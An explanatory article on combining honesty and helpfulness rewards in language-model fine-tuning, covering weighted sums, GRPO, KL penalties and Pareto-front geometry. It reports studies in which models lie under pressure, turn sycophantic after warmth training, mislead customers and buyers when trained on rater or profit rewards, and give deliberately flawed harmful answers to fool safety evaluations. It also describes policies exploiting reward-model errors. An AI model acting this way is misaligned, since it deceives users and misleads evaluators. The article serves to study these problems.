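# Training honesty and helpfulness with one weighted loss

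## What does it mean to put honesty and helpfulness in one loss?

After its first stage of training, a large language model can do little more than continue a piece of text. A second stage, called post-training or fine-tuning, turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Developers want this assistant to be both honest and helpful, among other things.

Training, however, works on one number at a time. The number can be a loss, which training pushes down, or a reward, which training pushes up. A loss is a reward with its sign flipped, so the choice between them is mostly convention. When there are two goals, a common approach is to score each goal separately, multiply each score by a fixed weight and add the results. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, call this the "dominant practical workaround". They call it a workaround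 because in general no single model gets the highest possible score on every goal.

### Honesty and accuracy

*Truthful AI* (2021) gives a widely used definition of an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe, while a truthful system mostly avoids stating falsehoods. *Representation Engineering* (2023) similarly distinguishes honesty, which is checked against the model's own beliefs, from truthfulness, which is checked against the facts. A model that gives a false answer may therefore have the fact wrong, and it is dishonest only if it has the fact right and states something else.

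*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when asked about the same fact three times in neutral terms. It compares that belief with what the model writes when a falsehood would be convenient, for example in a press statement. The model lied if its statement contradicts its belief, and was inaccurate if its belief contradicts the facts. Evasive replies are a separate category from lies. Among ten prominent models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2). Across 27 models, the ones trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). Those models are old now, but the finding still matters for reward design because rewarding accuracy is evidently not the same as rewarding honesty.

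The definition does not cover a model that has no settled belief to contradict but still misleads by guessing in a confident tone. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) collects broader definitions that do, such as one from Askell and colleagues (2021) that includes expressing uncertainty without misleading. OpenAI's published rules for its models, which the blogger thezvi lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, include separate ones for not lying, expressing uncertainty and avoiding factual errors. Honesty here means the first two together, so an honest model does not assert what it believes is false, and it expresses uncertainty when it is uncertain.

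Turning that into a number is difficult because a model's beliefs usually can't be observed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true. Developers therefore use proxies. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) assumes that when a common model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it has more likely made something up than learned a false belief. Under that assumption, developers can score honesty with an answer key, giving points for a correct answer or an appropriate "I don't know" and deducting points for a wrong assertion. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, describes the honesty reward as calibration (stated confidence that matches how often the model is right) plus acknowledgement of uncertainty.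 Scores that rely on an answer key also partly measure accuracy.

### Helpfulness

Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, start from the definition in the same 2021 work by Askell and colleagues, that a helpful assistant makes "a clear attempt to perform the task or answer the question posed". They then set up a simple scenario in which both qualities have exact values. A tour guide advises a tourist who is choosing among mushrooms, and each colour and texture is worth a certain number of points. A true remark scores +1 for honesty and a false one −1. Helpfulness is the number of points the tourist can expect after hearing the remark. If spots are really worth +1, then "Spots are +1" is honest and helpful, while "Spots are +2" is false but still leads the tourist to a good mushroom. The guide knows the true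 values, so what it believes is always true, which is seldom the case outside the laboratory.

Real users do not come with point values. Developers instead show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second network on the verdicts. This is a reward model, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard form:

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

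Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. A lead of two points means an 88% chance of winning the comparison. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so the scale has no natural zero. The formula also doesn't determine how many points of helpfulness one point of honesty is worth.

In practice, the honesty and helpfulness scores can overlap before anyone adds them. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) includes a prompt for an AI judge that labels helpfulness, with instructions to evaluate answers "in terms of helpfulness and honesty" and give one overall verdict.

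### How the reward changes the model

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A language model is a policy in this sense, since for any prompt it gives every possible answer some probability. Fine-tuning shifts those probabilities. One round of the procedure that Lambert describes runs as follows:

1. The training program draws a prompt from a dataset.
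2. The current policy produces one or more answers by sampling.
3. A reward model, a checking program or a person scores each complete answer.
4. An optimiser adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less.
5. The next round starts from the adjusted policy.

No one shows the model a correct answer, so the optimiser can only raise or lower the probability of outputs that the policy already sometimes produces.

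The score is a stand-in for what the developer wants, and pushing hard on a stand-in is risky. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the typical failure, in which the policy collapses onto a narrow set of answers that exploit the reward model's errors. The usual guard is a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximises

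average reward − β · KL(policy, starting model)

where β is the price of drifting away. This target has an exact solution, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, use in their derivations:

new probability ∝ starting probability · exp(reward / β)

An extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 2.7 when the penalty's weight, β, is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The penalty limits the damage from a bad score but doesn't correct the score, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues. Some recent large training runs have omitted the penalty.

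Many recent experiments carry out step 4 with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper. The older standard method trains an extra network, typically as large as the model itself, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO drops that network, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, and compares several answers to the same prompt with one another:

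advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

An answer with a positive advantage becomes more probable. If every answer in the group has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### The weighted sum

With both scores in hand, the combined reward is

R = w · honesty + (1 − w) · helpfulness

where w is a fixed number between 0 and 1, the stated weight on honesty. The literature calls this linear scalarization. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so maximising R is ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward, an equivalence that *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) states formally. The sampling, the KL penalty and GRPO all work as before.

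Suppose a user asks what year a small-town bridge opened, and the model has only a vague idea. Suppose also that the helpfulness rater likes specific answers and cannot check them. The scores below are invented.

| Sampled answer | Honesty | Helpfulness | R at w = 0.5 | Advantage | R at w = 0.2 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1887", stated flatly | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | −0.52 | 0.72 | +0.93 |
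| "Probably the 1880s, but I'm not sure" | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 | +1.57 | 0.68 | +0.70 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | +0.07 | 0.28 | −1.63 |
| A flat year with a made-up anecdote | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 | −1.12 | 0.56 | 0.00 |

Training reinforces the hedged answer most strongly at w = 0.5, but at w = 0.2 it favors the bluff and heavily penalizes "I don't know." The hedge is reinforced more than the bluff only when w is above about 0.23.

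Developers can also add the objectives together later in the process, by giving each its own loss and training the model to minimise w times the honesty loss plus (1 − w) times the helpfulness loss. Zhou and colleagues test this on harmlessness and helpfulness using Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. They mix two sets of pairs and multiply the loss on each set by its weight.

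The proportions of the dataset can also set the weights, so that none appear in the formula. If a dataset combines 3,000 honesty examples with 7,000 helpfulness examples and every example counts equally, the average loss is 0.3 times the average honesty loss plus 0.7 times the average helpfulness loss. Lambert's account of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, describes this kind of mixture for a different pair of goals. The fine-tuning set had about 800,000 samples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems and one quarter general queries.

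These versions are similar because the gradient of a sum (the direction in which training moves the parameters) is the sum of the gradients, but they differ in where the two objectives trade off. If the rewards are summed for each answer, a bluff's helpfulness can offset its dishonesty. In a mixed dataset, an honesty example may have no helpfulness score, so the objectives interact only through the parameters they share. An objective's effective weight is its actual influence on the updates, which can be larger or smaller than its stated weight suggests because of details such as normalisation and answer length.

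### Domination and the Pareto front

Some comparisons between models need no weights. Paunova gives the usual definition: one policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The policies that nothing dominates form the Pareto front. On the front, improving one objective means giving up some of another. Here are four imaginary models with average scores:

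| Model | Honesty | Helpfulness | On the front? | R at w = 0.2 | R at w = 0.5 | R at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | yes | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.75 | yes | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.90 | yes | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.70 | no, B dominates it | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Model D does worse than B at every weight, so no choice of w would select it. C is best when w is below one third, B when w is between one third and 0.7, and A when w is above 0.7. Every model on the front in this example is best at some weight, but other fronts contain good compromises that no weight would select.

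### The appeal of a single dial

A table like this shows why developers use a weighted sum. It is simple, it runs on software they already have, and for a given w it takes one training run to produce one model. Developers can also change w to adjust the balance between the two goals. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) varies the weight to trade helpfulness against harmlessness, while holding the KL distance from the starting model at 0.1 so that differences in drift do not affect the comparison.

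Changing the weighting between honesty and helpfulness after training means training again. Zhou and colleagues describe the standard way of mapping out a Pareto front as a separate run for each weighting. The choice of weighting also matters to whoever uses the model. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that if two weightings favour different answers, a model trained on one of them with a weak enough KL penalty falls short by the standard of the other.

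The result therefore depends on w in two ways. First, some fixed value of w must make the intended behaviour score higher than the alternatives. That behaviour might be a model that answers fully when it has the relevant information and says when it doesn't. Second, training must reach that behaviour, and it may not if one objective dominates the other along the way. Whether both conditions can hold for honesty and helpfulness is partly a geometric question and partly an experimental one, and much of the experimental evidence concerns other pairs of goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness or accuracy and length.

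## When do honesty and helpfulness pull apart?

The weight between honesty and helpfulness matters only when no available answer is best on both. Often, one answer is. If a user asks for the capital of France and the model has learned it, "Paris" gets full marks on both at any value of w. The goals conflict when the user wants something false, such as a reference letter that hides a dismissal. The question about the small-town bridge fits neither case, because the bluff looked helpful only to a rater who couldn't check the date.

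*Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) describes an ongoing debate about whether helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness trade off or reinforce one another. Part of the disagreement comes from experiments that mix cases where they trade off with cases where they reinforce one another.

### The mushroom experiment

The tour-guide game that Liu and colleagues set up in 2024 measures the trade-off unusually directly, though the models they tested are now old. The model plays the guide and sends one short message, such as "Spotted is worth +1", before the tourist picks one of three mushrooms. Each mushroom has a colour and a pattern, and its worth is the sum of the values of those two features. A message gives one of the three colours or three patterns one of five values from −2 to +2, so there are 30 possible messages.

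To score helpfulness, the researchers assume that the tourist believes the message, averages over everything it leaves open, and tends to pick the mushroom that then looks best. A combined score adds the two qualities:

U = λ · helpfulness + (1 − λ) · honesty

The weight λ is on helpfulness, so it corresponds to 1 − w in the formula for R. The researchers took finished models and found the λ that best explained their messages; nobody trained a model on this sum. They assumed that a model sends each message with probability proportional to exp(β · U), where β sets how consistently it picks the best one. A fitted λ is easiest to interpret as a threshold for how much more a false message must help the tourist to score higher overall than a true one. A false message scores two points lower on honesty, so the threshold is 2(1 − λ)/λ points, which is 2 points at λ = 0.5 and about a third of a point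 at λ = 0.85.

The table gives the results for five of the seven models, with and without an instruction to reason step by step before answering.

| Model | Reasoning first? | True messages | Helpful messages | Fitted λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | no | 41% | 51% | 0.56 |
| | yes | 56% | 87% | 0.80 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | no | 59% | 74% | 0.68 |
| | yes | 57% | 94% | 0.90 |
| Mixtral | no | 63% | 61% | 0.55 |
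| | yes | 55% | 60% | 0.65 |
| Mixtral Instruct | no | 91% | 72% | 0.50 |
| | yes | 57% | 83% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4 | no | 100% | 90% | 0.35 |
| | yes | 100% | 91% | 0.32 |

Llama 2 Chat and Mixtral Instruct, which were trained on human preferences, were both more honest and more helpful than the versions before that training. Step-by-step reasoning moved the fitted weight toward helpfulness, with very strong statistical evidence in four of the seven models. Its effect on truthfulness was less uniform, with a large drop only in Mixtral Instruct and an increase in the original Llama 2. It also made the false messages more useful. In Llama 2 Chat, the share of false messages that helped the tourist rose from 54% to 90%.

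In one of the published transcripts, "lie" seems too strong a word. The patch held a striped blue mushroom worth −2, a spotted green one worth +1 and a solid blue one worth 0. Mixtral Instruct correctly worked out that the spotted green one was best, then sent "Green is worth +1". Green was worth −1 and the whole mushroom was worth +1, so the model may well have mixed up the two values. The true message "Spotted is worth +2" would have sent the tourist to the same mushroom. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo nearly always found messages that were both true and helpful, which suggests that honesty and helpfulness conflict very little for a capable model in this version of the game.

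A second experiment forced a choice between honesty and helpfulness. The model saw a ready-made message and could only send it or stay silent, so it could not replace a false remark that steered the tourist away from a bad mushroom with a true one. GPT-4's fitted λ, the weight on helpfulness, was then 0.02, and GPT-4 Turbo's was 0.18. With reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo's λ was 0.06, but it rose to 0.75 when the model was told that the guide's job was to get tourists tasty mushrooms and that lying was allowed. The original Mixtral had a λ of 1.00 and Mixtral Instruct only 0.08, but preference training probably improved honesty less than this difference suggests. A model that ignores the truth altogether gets the same λ as one that knowingly sacrifices it, and only 30% of the messages that the original Mixtral approved were true. Llama 2 reached 31% by approving every message.

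*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses a related game based on a classic economic model. An adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends the user a message about it that the user can't verify. Sending the message doesn't itself reduce the adviser's payoff, which differs from the user's by an adjustable amount. This difference in payoffs changes who gains from a falsehood. The listener gains in the mushroom game, but someone else gains in most of the recent experiments with sales, persuasion and bargaining.

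### Preference training and factual accuracy

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) seems to contradict the finding that preference training improves honesty. The researchers trained four small models, of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, on about 100,000 examples of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The models first learned to imitate the preferred answers, then went through either reinforcement learning or Direct Preference Optimization. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, fell by an average of 25%.

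That figure appears to be relative. The same summary reports a 31% improvement on an ethics test where the error rate fell from 56.8% to about 39%, a drop of some 17 points, or 31% of the starting value. If the TruthfulQA figure is also relative, a model that began at 40% would have ended near 30%. The researchers call the decrease slight in one caption. They used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA with four or five options, so guessing scores 20% to 25%.

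TruthfulQA also measures accuracy, or whether a model can pick out the correct answer. The mushroom game puts all the relevant facts in the prompt and measures whether the model passes them on. A model could easily improve at one and get worse at the other. Most of the drop on TruthfulQA came from the imitation stage, before training used any reward, and the preference data had no separate honesty label. The study is therefore weak evidence about a weighted sum that includes honesty.

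In a test more relevant to honesty, Li and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with stereotypes about groups of people. The rate of agreement rose from below 40% to above 80% after training. The researchers suggest that the helpfulness data made the models more inclined to agree with whatever a user asserts, a tendency known as sycophancy.

### Training for warmth

The best recent evidence on sycophancy comes from training models to use a friendly tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They fine-tuned five models on the rewrites, then asked the models questions with known answers about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

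The original models gave wrong answers 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. The warm versions were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 when the user sounded sad. In one example, a warm model agrees with a dejected user who thinks the Earth is flat. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average in the main analysis.

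Several controls suggest that warmth itself was responsible. When the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same replies rewritten in a cold style, these versions did about as well as the originals or better. Reply length explained little of the gap. The warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The models apparently retained much of their knowledge but used it less when the truth meant contradicting someone. Calling this dishonesty is a plausible inference, but nobody measured the models' beliefs.

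A reply to the flat-Earth question can be kind about the user's mood and still say the Earth is round, and the training examples were supposed to preserve the facts. Accuracy fell anyway, possibly because warmth and agreement go together in the human conversations that models learn from. Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy jointly but leave open whether that would preserve both. Their experiment trained only for warmth, so it shows what can happen to honesty when it is not also a training goal.

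An older result suggests that training for honesty does little harm to helpfulness on ordinary requests. *Alignment for Honesty* trained a model to decline questions it couldn't answer, then tested it on general requests such as summaries and creative writing. The average rating given by GPT-4 fell from 8.62 to 8.61 out of 10. Such requests seldom depend on a fact the model lacks, so the test doesn't measure how helpfulness changes when the model says "I don't know" instead of answering.

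### Raters who cannot check

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated customers, voters or readers compared two versions of each text, and training reinforced the version the majority chose. The instructions told the models to stay truthful, but the reward did not depend on whether they did. A separate model then checked each text against its source for misleading content.

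In the variant that also trained the models to predict the audience's comments, the share of Llama's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Qwen's share rose from 0.91% to 1.27%, although its pitches hardly sold better than before. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%, while Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. The abstract's relative increases, such as 188.6% for Qwen's disinformation, sound more alarming than these rates, but average misconduct did rise after training in nine of the ten comparisons.

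A pitch for a watch case shows how such a reward works. After training, the model described the case as soft, flexible silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. The customers compared pitches, and a pitch doesn't show whether a material is real or invented. Human buyers have the same difficulty. When people chose between pitches from the trained and untrained Llama, they picked the trained one in 520 of 925 cases.

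A much larger study of persuasion found a similar pattern. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing the prompt increased it by up to 27%. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate. The researchers attribute the gains to the models' ability to bring up relevant information quickly. People can hardly check a steady supply of political claims during a live conversation.

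Results in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) suggest that a reward model, like the people whose verdicts it learned from, can reward answers that only seem helpful. The paper compares reward models trained for helpfulness alone, for harmlessness alone and for both. The helpfulness-only models did best on standard helpfulness tests, while those trained on harmlessness did better on tests that penalise answers that seem helpful but are imprecise or misleading. Because the paper studied harmlessness rather than honesty, it is uncertain how far the result applies to honesty.

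### When somebody wants the falsehood

Some users want to hear that they are right. In *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"), Lee (2026) describes a Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026. Eleven models endorsed users' conduct 49 percentage points more often than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time. In an experiment with 2,405 people, those who talked to a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise, but they also trusted that model more and were more eager to use it again.

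These users may have wanted flattery, or they may have wanted good advice and mistaken flattery for it. The model gets a high rating either way, so a developer who sees only the rating can't tell whether honesty conflicted with the user's wishes or the user made a mistake.

Bargaining gives a clearer case, because a seller can profit if the buyer believes something false. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had models haggle over groceries. Each side had a limit price, and in some rounds one side knew both limits while the other knew only its own and a range for its opponent's. A judge model scored the informed side's honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 is an outright lie, 1 is misleading but technically true, and 2 is withholding information without lying. All five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when only one side knew both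 limits.

Informed sellers using Claude Opus 4.7 misled uninformed buyers but still got the smaller share of the available gain from trade, about 28% to the buyers' 69%. When the researchers then used reinforcement learning to train agents on profit, the agents became stronger bargainers and less honest. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes this as a recurring finding that AI agents' behaviour in markets tends to degrade once honesty and payoff conflict.

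Honesty and helpfulness can also conflict when an agent has to keep a secret. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents for different users have to coordinate, and the others press an agent to give a reason on the record. It can't give one without disclosing a secret or making something up, and declining makes the task harder to complete. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trains agents to protect such secrets and rewards them according to how little an opponent can recover from their replies. It leaves truthfulness out of the reward and treats it as "a fixed operating boundary rather than an objective". It also designs the tasks so that the agent never needs to reveal the secret to finish them, which removes the hardest version of the conflict.

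Sometimes the falsehood serves the developer's safety goals. In *Dishonesty in Helpful and Harmless Alignment*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2024) used interpretability tools to examine models' internal activity and detected dishonesty when the models gave harmless responses. Increasing the models' honesty could make them harmful. More recently, *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* found that some frontier models answer dangerous requests with instructions that sound harmful but contain deliberate, subtle errors. Here honesty competes with harmlessness, but the conflict is at least partly avoidable because an open refusal is both honest and harmless. Huang and colleagues also report that adding a training term that acts on the models' internal representations made them more honest, helpful and harmless at the same time.

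### What a weight can settle

Suppose an honest answer scores 1 for honesty and a false one 0, and that the false one scores g points higher on helpfulness. The weighted sum favours the honest answer when

w > g / (1 + g)

In the bridge example, the bluff scored 0.3 points higher than the hedge on helpfulness, which gives the earlier threshold of about 0.23. The effect w can have depends on where g comes from.

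In the "Paris" example, g is negative because any false answer is also less helpful, so the honest answer scores higher at every w. If training still produces false answers, as it did with the warm models, the cause is in the data or the training process. A larger honesty term might counteract that cause, even though the two goals don't conflict here.

When the rater can't check the answer, g mostly measures how convincing the bluff is. A rater who looked up the bridge and found that 1887 was wrong would score the bluff close to zero, and the hedge would win on both honesty and helpfulness. Without the lookup, the w needed for the hedge to win varies with the rater and the prompt. If the bluff leads by 0.7 points instead of 0.3, w has to be above 0.41. Training also tends to increase the lead, since it reinforces whatever the rater finds convincing. The developer could set w high enough for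 the most convincing bluff, but the same w would undervalue real help on every other prompt. Giving the rater a source to check against removes the error in g.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) argues that honesty can in principle be reduced to helpfulness and harmlessness, because an aligned assistant should be honest because people value honesty. If so, a perfect helpfulness rating would already be lower for a harmfully deceptive response. On this view, a separate honesty term partly corrects for what raters miss, and its weight has no natural value.

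A developer might want to weigh g against honesty only when the falsehood really benefits someone, as when the seller earns more or the tourist gets a better mushroom. Someone has to decide how large a benefit would justify a false statement, if any would, and w expresses that decision. A fixed w can still produce different behaviour in different situations. Liu and colleagues note that people asked for the time usually round it to the nearest five minutes, but give the exact time to someone who is setting a watch. Rounding doesn't help that person, so the same w can favour rounding in the first case and the exact time in the second.

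A fixed weight on honesty is less suitable when the importance of honesty changes with the situation. People in the original mushroom study put more weight on truth when their instructions emphasised honesty, and more on the tourist's choice when the instructions emphasised helpfulness. A developer may likewise want a model to exaggerate a little in an advertisement but not at all in medical advice, even if the exaggeration would please both users equally.

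## Can some choice of weights reach every good compromise?

On some Pareto fronts, tuning w never finds certain good balances between honesty and helpfulness. The earlier table of four imaginary models didn't have this problem, because every model on its front was best at some value of w. Developers rely on this property when they train at one weighting, look at the result and adjust w, expecting to eventually reach the balance they want.

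### A compromise that no weight selects

Suppose a user asks an assistant about a short story that is competent but opens slowly. The flattering answer calls the story ready for a magazine. The blunt answer calls the opening dull and stops there. The candid answer admits that the opening drags, softens this with some praise and suggests a cut. Written as (honesty, helpfulness), their invented scores are (0.2, 0.9), (0.9, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5). None of the three dominates another, so all of them are on the front. Their combined rewards are:

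- flattering: 0.9 − 0.7w
- blunt: 0.2 + 0.7w
- candid: 0.5

As w rises, the flattering answer's score falls at the same rate as the blunt answer's score rises. Both score 0.55 at w = 0.5, and at any other weight one of them scores higher. The candid answer scores 0.5 at every weight, so it never has the highest score.

| w | Flattering | Blunt | Candid at (0.5, 0.5) | Candid at (0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
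| 0.2 | **0.76** | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | **0.62** | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 | **0.60** |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | **0.62** | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | **0.76** | 0.50 | 0.60 |

In the last column, the candid answer scores (0.6, 0.6) instead, and it wins whenever w is between 3/7 and 4/7, or roughly 0.43 and 0.57. An answer with equal scores can win only if both are above 0.55, so no weight selects it at 0.54, just as none does at 0.5.

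Better scoring might help here, but a finer search over w would not. The candid answer is the only one that would help the user fix the story, and a rater who noticed this could well give it the extra tenth. The scale of the scores also matters. If the developer took the square root of every score before weighting it, each scorer would still rank the answers in the same order, but the candid answer would win at w = 0.5, by 0.707 to 0.698.

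### The supporting line

Suppose we plot the example with honesty on the horizontal axis and helpfulness on the vertical axis. Points with the same combined reward R lie on a straight line with slope −w/(1 − w), so w sets the tilt of the line. Maximising R means sliding the line up and to the right, at a fixed tilt, as far as it can go while still touching an available point. Mathematicians call the line in this position a supporting line.

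A supporting line can touch the front only at points that stick out or lie on a straight edge. The segment from the flattering answer to the blunt one passes through (0.55, 0.55), and the candid answer lies behind it. As a line of any tilt moves outward, it therefore passes the candid answer before it reaches at least one of the two extremes. A front with a dent like this is non-convex. On a convex front, every point sticks out or lies on a straight edge, so every point has a supporting line.

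The basic properties of weighted sums have long been known. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, cite work by Geoffrion from 1968 for them. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, gave a geometrical argument for why the method finds points from all parts of the Pareto front only when the front is convex.

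Das and Dennis also explained why evenly spaced weights tend to give unevenly spaced results, even on a convex front. The line stops where its slope matches the front's. Along a nearly straight stretch, the front's slope hardly changes, so a tiny step in w can move the result from one end of the stretch to the other. Around a tight bend, the slope changes quickly, so many different weights give almost the same result. With the candid answer at (0.6, 0.6), a developer who tries w = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 gets the flattering answer all four times.

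### Policies that mix their answers

So far we have assumed that the model always gives the same answer. But a language model is a policy, so it can give the flattering answer with probability p and the blunt one the rest of the time. Its average honesty is then 0.2p + 0.9(1 − p) and its average helpfulness is 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p). As p goes from 0 to 1, these averages move along the straight segment between the two extremes. Choosing at random between any two policies likewise gives averages on the segment between their scores, so the set of average scores that policies can reach contains the whole segment between any two of its points. This means the set is convex and has no dents.

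Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for a harder case, in which the policy acts over many steps and chooses each action by looking only at the current situation. Such a policy can't toss a coin at the start and remember the result. They show that the reachable set is still convex, so every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some choice of weights. For more than a decade, researchers had assumed that the set was irregular in this case, and this was their main reason for distrusting weighted sums. Qiu and colleagues add that the set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and a finite number of corners. They also show that the result holds only if policies can act randomly. Among policies that must always act the same way in the same situation, there are Pareto-optimal ones that no choice of weights can reach, as with the candid answer.

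*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) sets out one more condition, that the objectives share the same dynamics. This means that an action has the same chance of leading to each next situation whichever objective the developer is scoring. When the condition holds, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum with all weights positive. Honesty and helpfulness meet the condition when both scores come from the same conversations. They might not if a developer scored honesty with one simulated user and helpfulness with another who reacted differently. Then the reachable set can be non-convex for policies without memory. The set is convex again for policies that use the whole history, as a language model can with a conversation, but finding the best policy for given weights becomes NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

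An even mixture of flattery and bluntness averages (0.55, 0.55), which beats the candid answer's (0.5, 0.5) on both objectives. Once mixtures count, a policy that always gives the candid answer is therefore no longer Pareto-optimal. Every policy that is Pareto-optimal can be reached with some choice of weights.

Designers may reasonably object to this mixture, because half the users hear that the story is ready for a magazine, the other half hear that the opening is dull, and no one gets a balanced answer. If the second objective were brevity, the average might be what matters, because it determines the computing bill. Honesty is different because a misled writer gains nothing from another writer's blunt review.

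Mixtures are also hard to obtain on purpose. At w = 0.5 every mixture of the two extremes has the same reward, 0.55, so training on the weighted sum does not favor any particular mixture. Qiu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pair of extremes nearly identical to this one, (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). At any other weight the best policy is one of the extremes, so it always flatters at w = 0.49 and is always blunt at w = 0.51. Lu, Herman and Yu point out that almost all weights lead to a corner of the polytope, and that a developer who hit the exact weight for an edge would get an arbitrary point on it. Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend a non-linear rule, Tchebycheff scalarization, under which each point on the edge has its own setting.

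GRPO makes the flip especially abrupt. If half the sampled answers in a group are flattering and half are blunt, all the rewards are equal at w = 0.5, so every advantage is zero and the mixture doesn't change. At w = 0.49, the flattering answers score only 0.014 points higher. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the flattering answers get an advantage of +1 and the blunt ones −1, the same as if the gap were half a point.

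### Many prompts, one dial

A real model answers many kinds of prompt, so changing the weight seems to shift its behaviour more smoothly than it does. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) describes the front for a policy that faces many situations. Each corner is a deterministic policy. Neighbouring corners differ in what the policy does in exactly one situation, and along the edge between them the policy randomises only in that situation. The paper's application is a sensor deciding when to transmit, but a stream of unrelated prompts also fits its assumptions, with each prompt as a situation.

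Suppose that the assistant reviews code, short stories and wedding speeches, and that it can either flatter or be blunt about each. The honesty gained and the helpfulness lost by being blunt differ between them:

| Prompt | Honesty gained | Helpfulness lost | Blunt when w is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Short story | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Wedding speech | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

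As w rises, the best policy turns blunt about code, then stories, then speeches, so average honesty goes up in three steps. With thousands of kinds of prompt, the steps would be too small to see, and a plot of the average scores would look like a smooth, convex front. Yet on any one prompt the model would still be fully flattering or fully blunt. For some purposes designers want this, because the model becomes honest first where honesty reduces helpfulness least. But the candid answer still loses on the short story at every w.

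### What the KL penalty changes

The account of sudden flips omits the KL penalty, which subtracts β · KL(policy, starting model) from the average reward. With this penalty, the best policy is nearly always a mixture.

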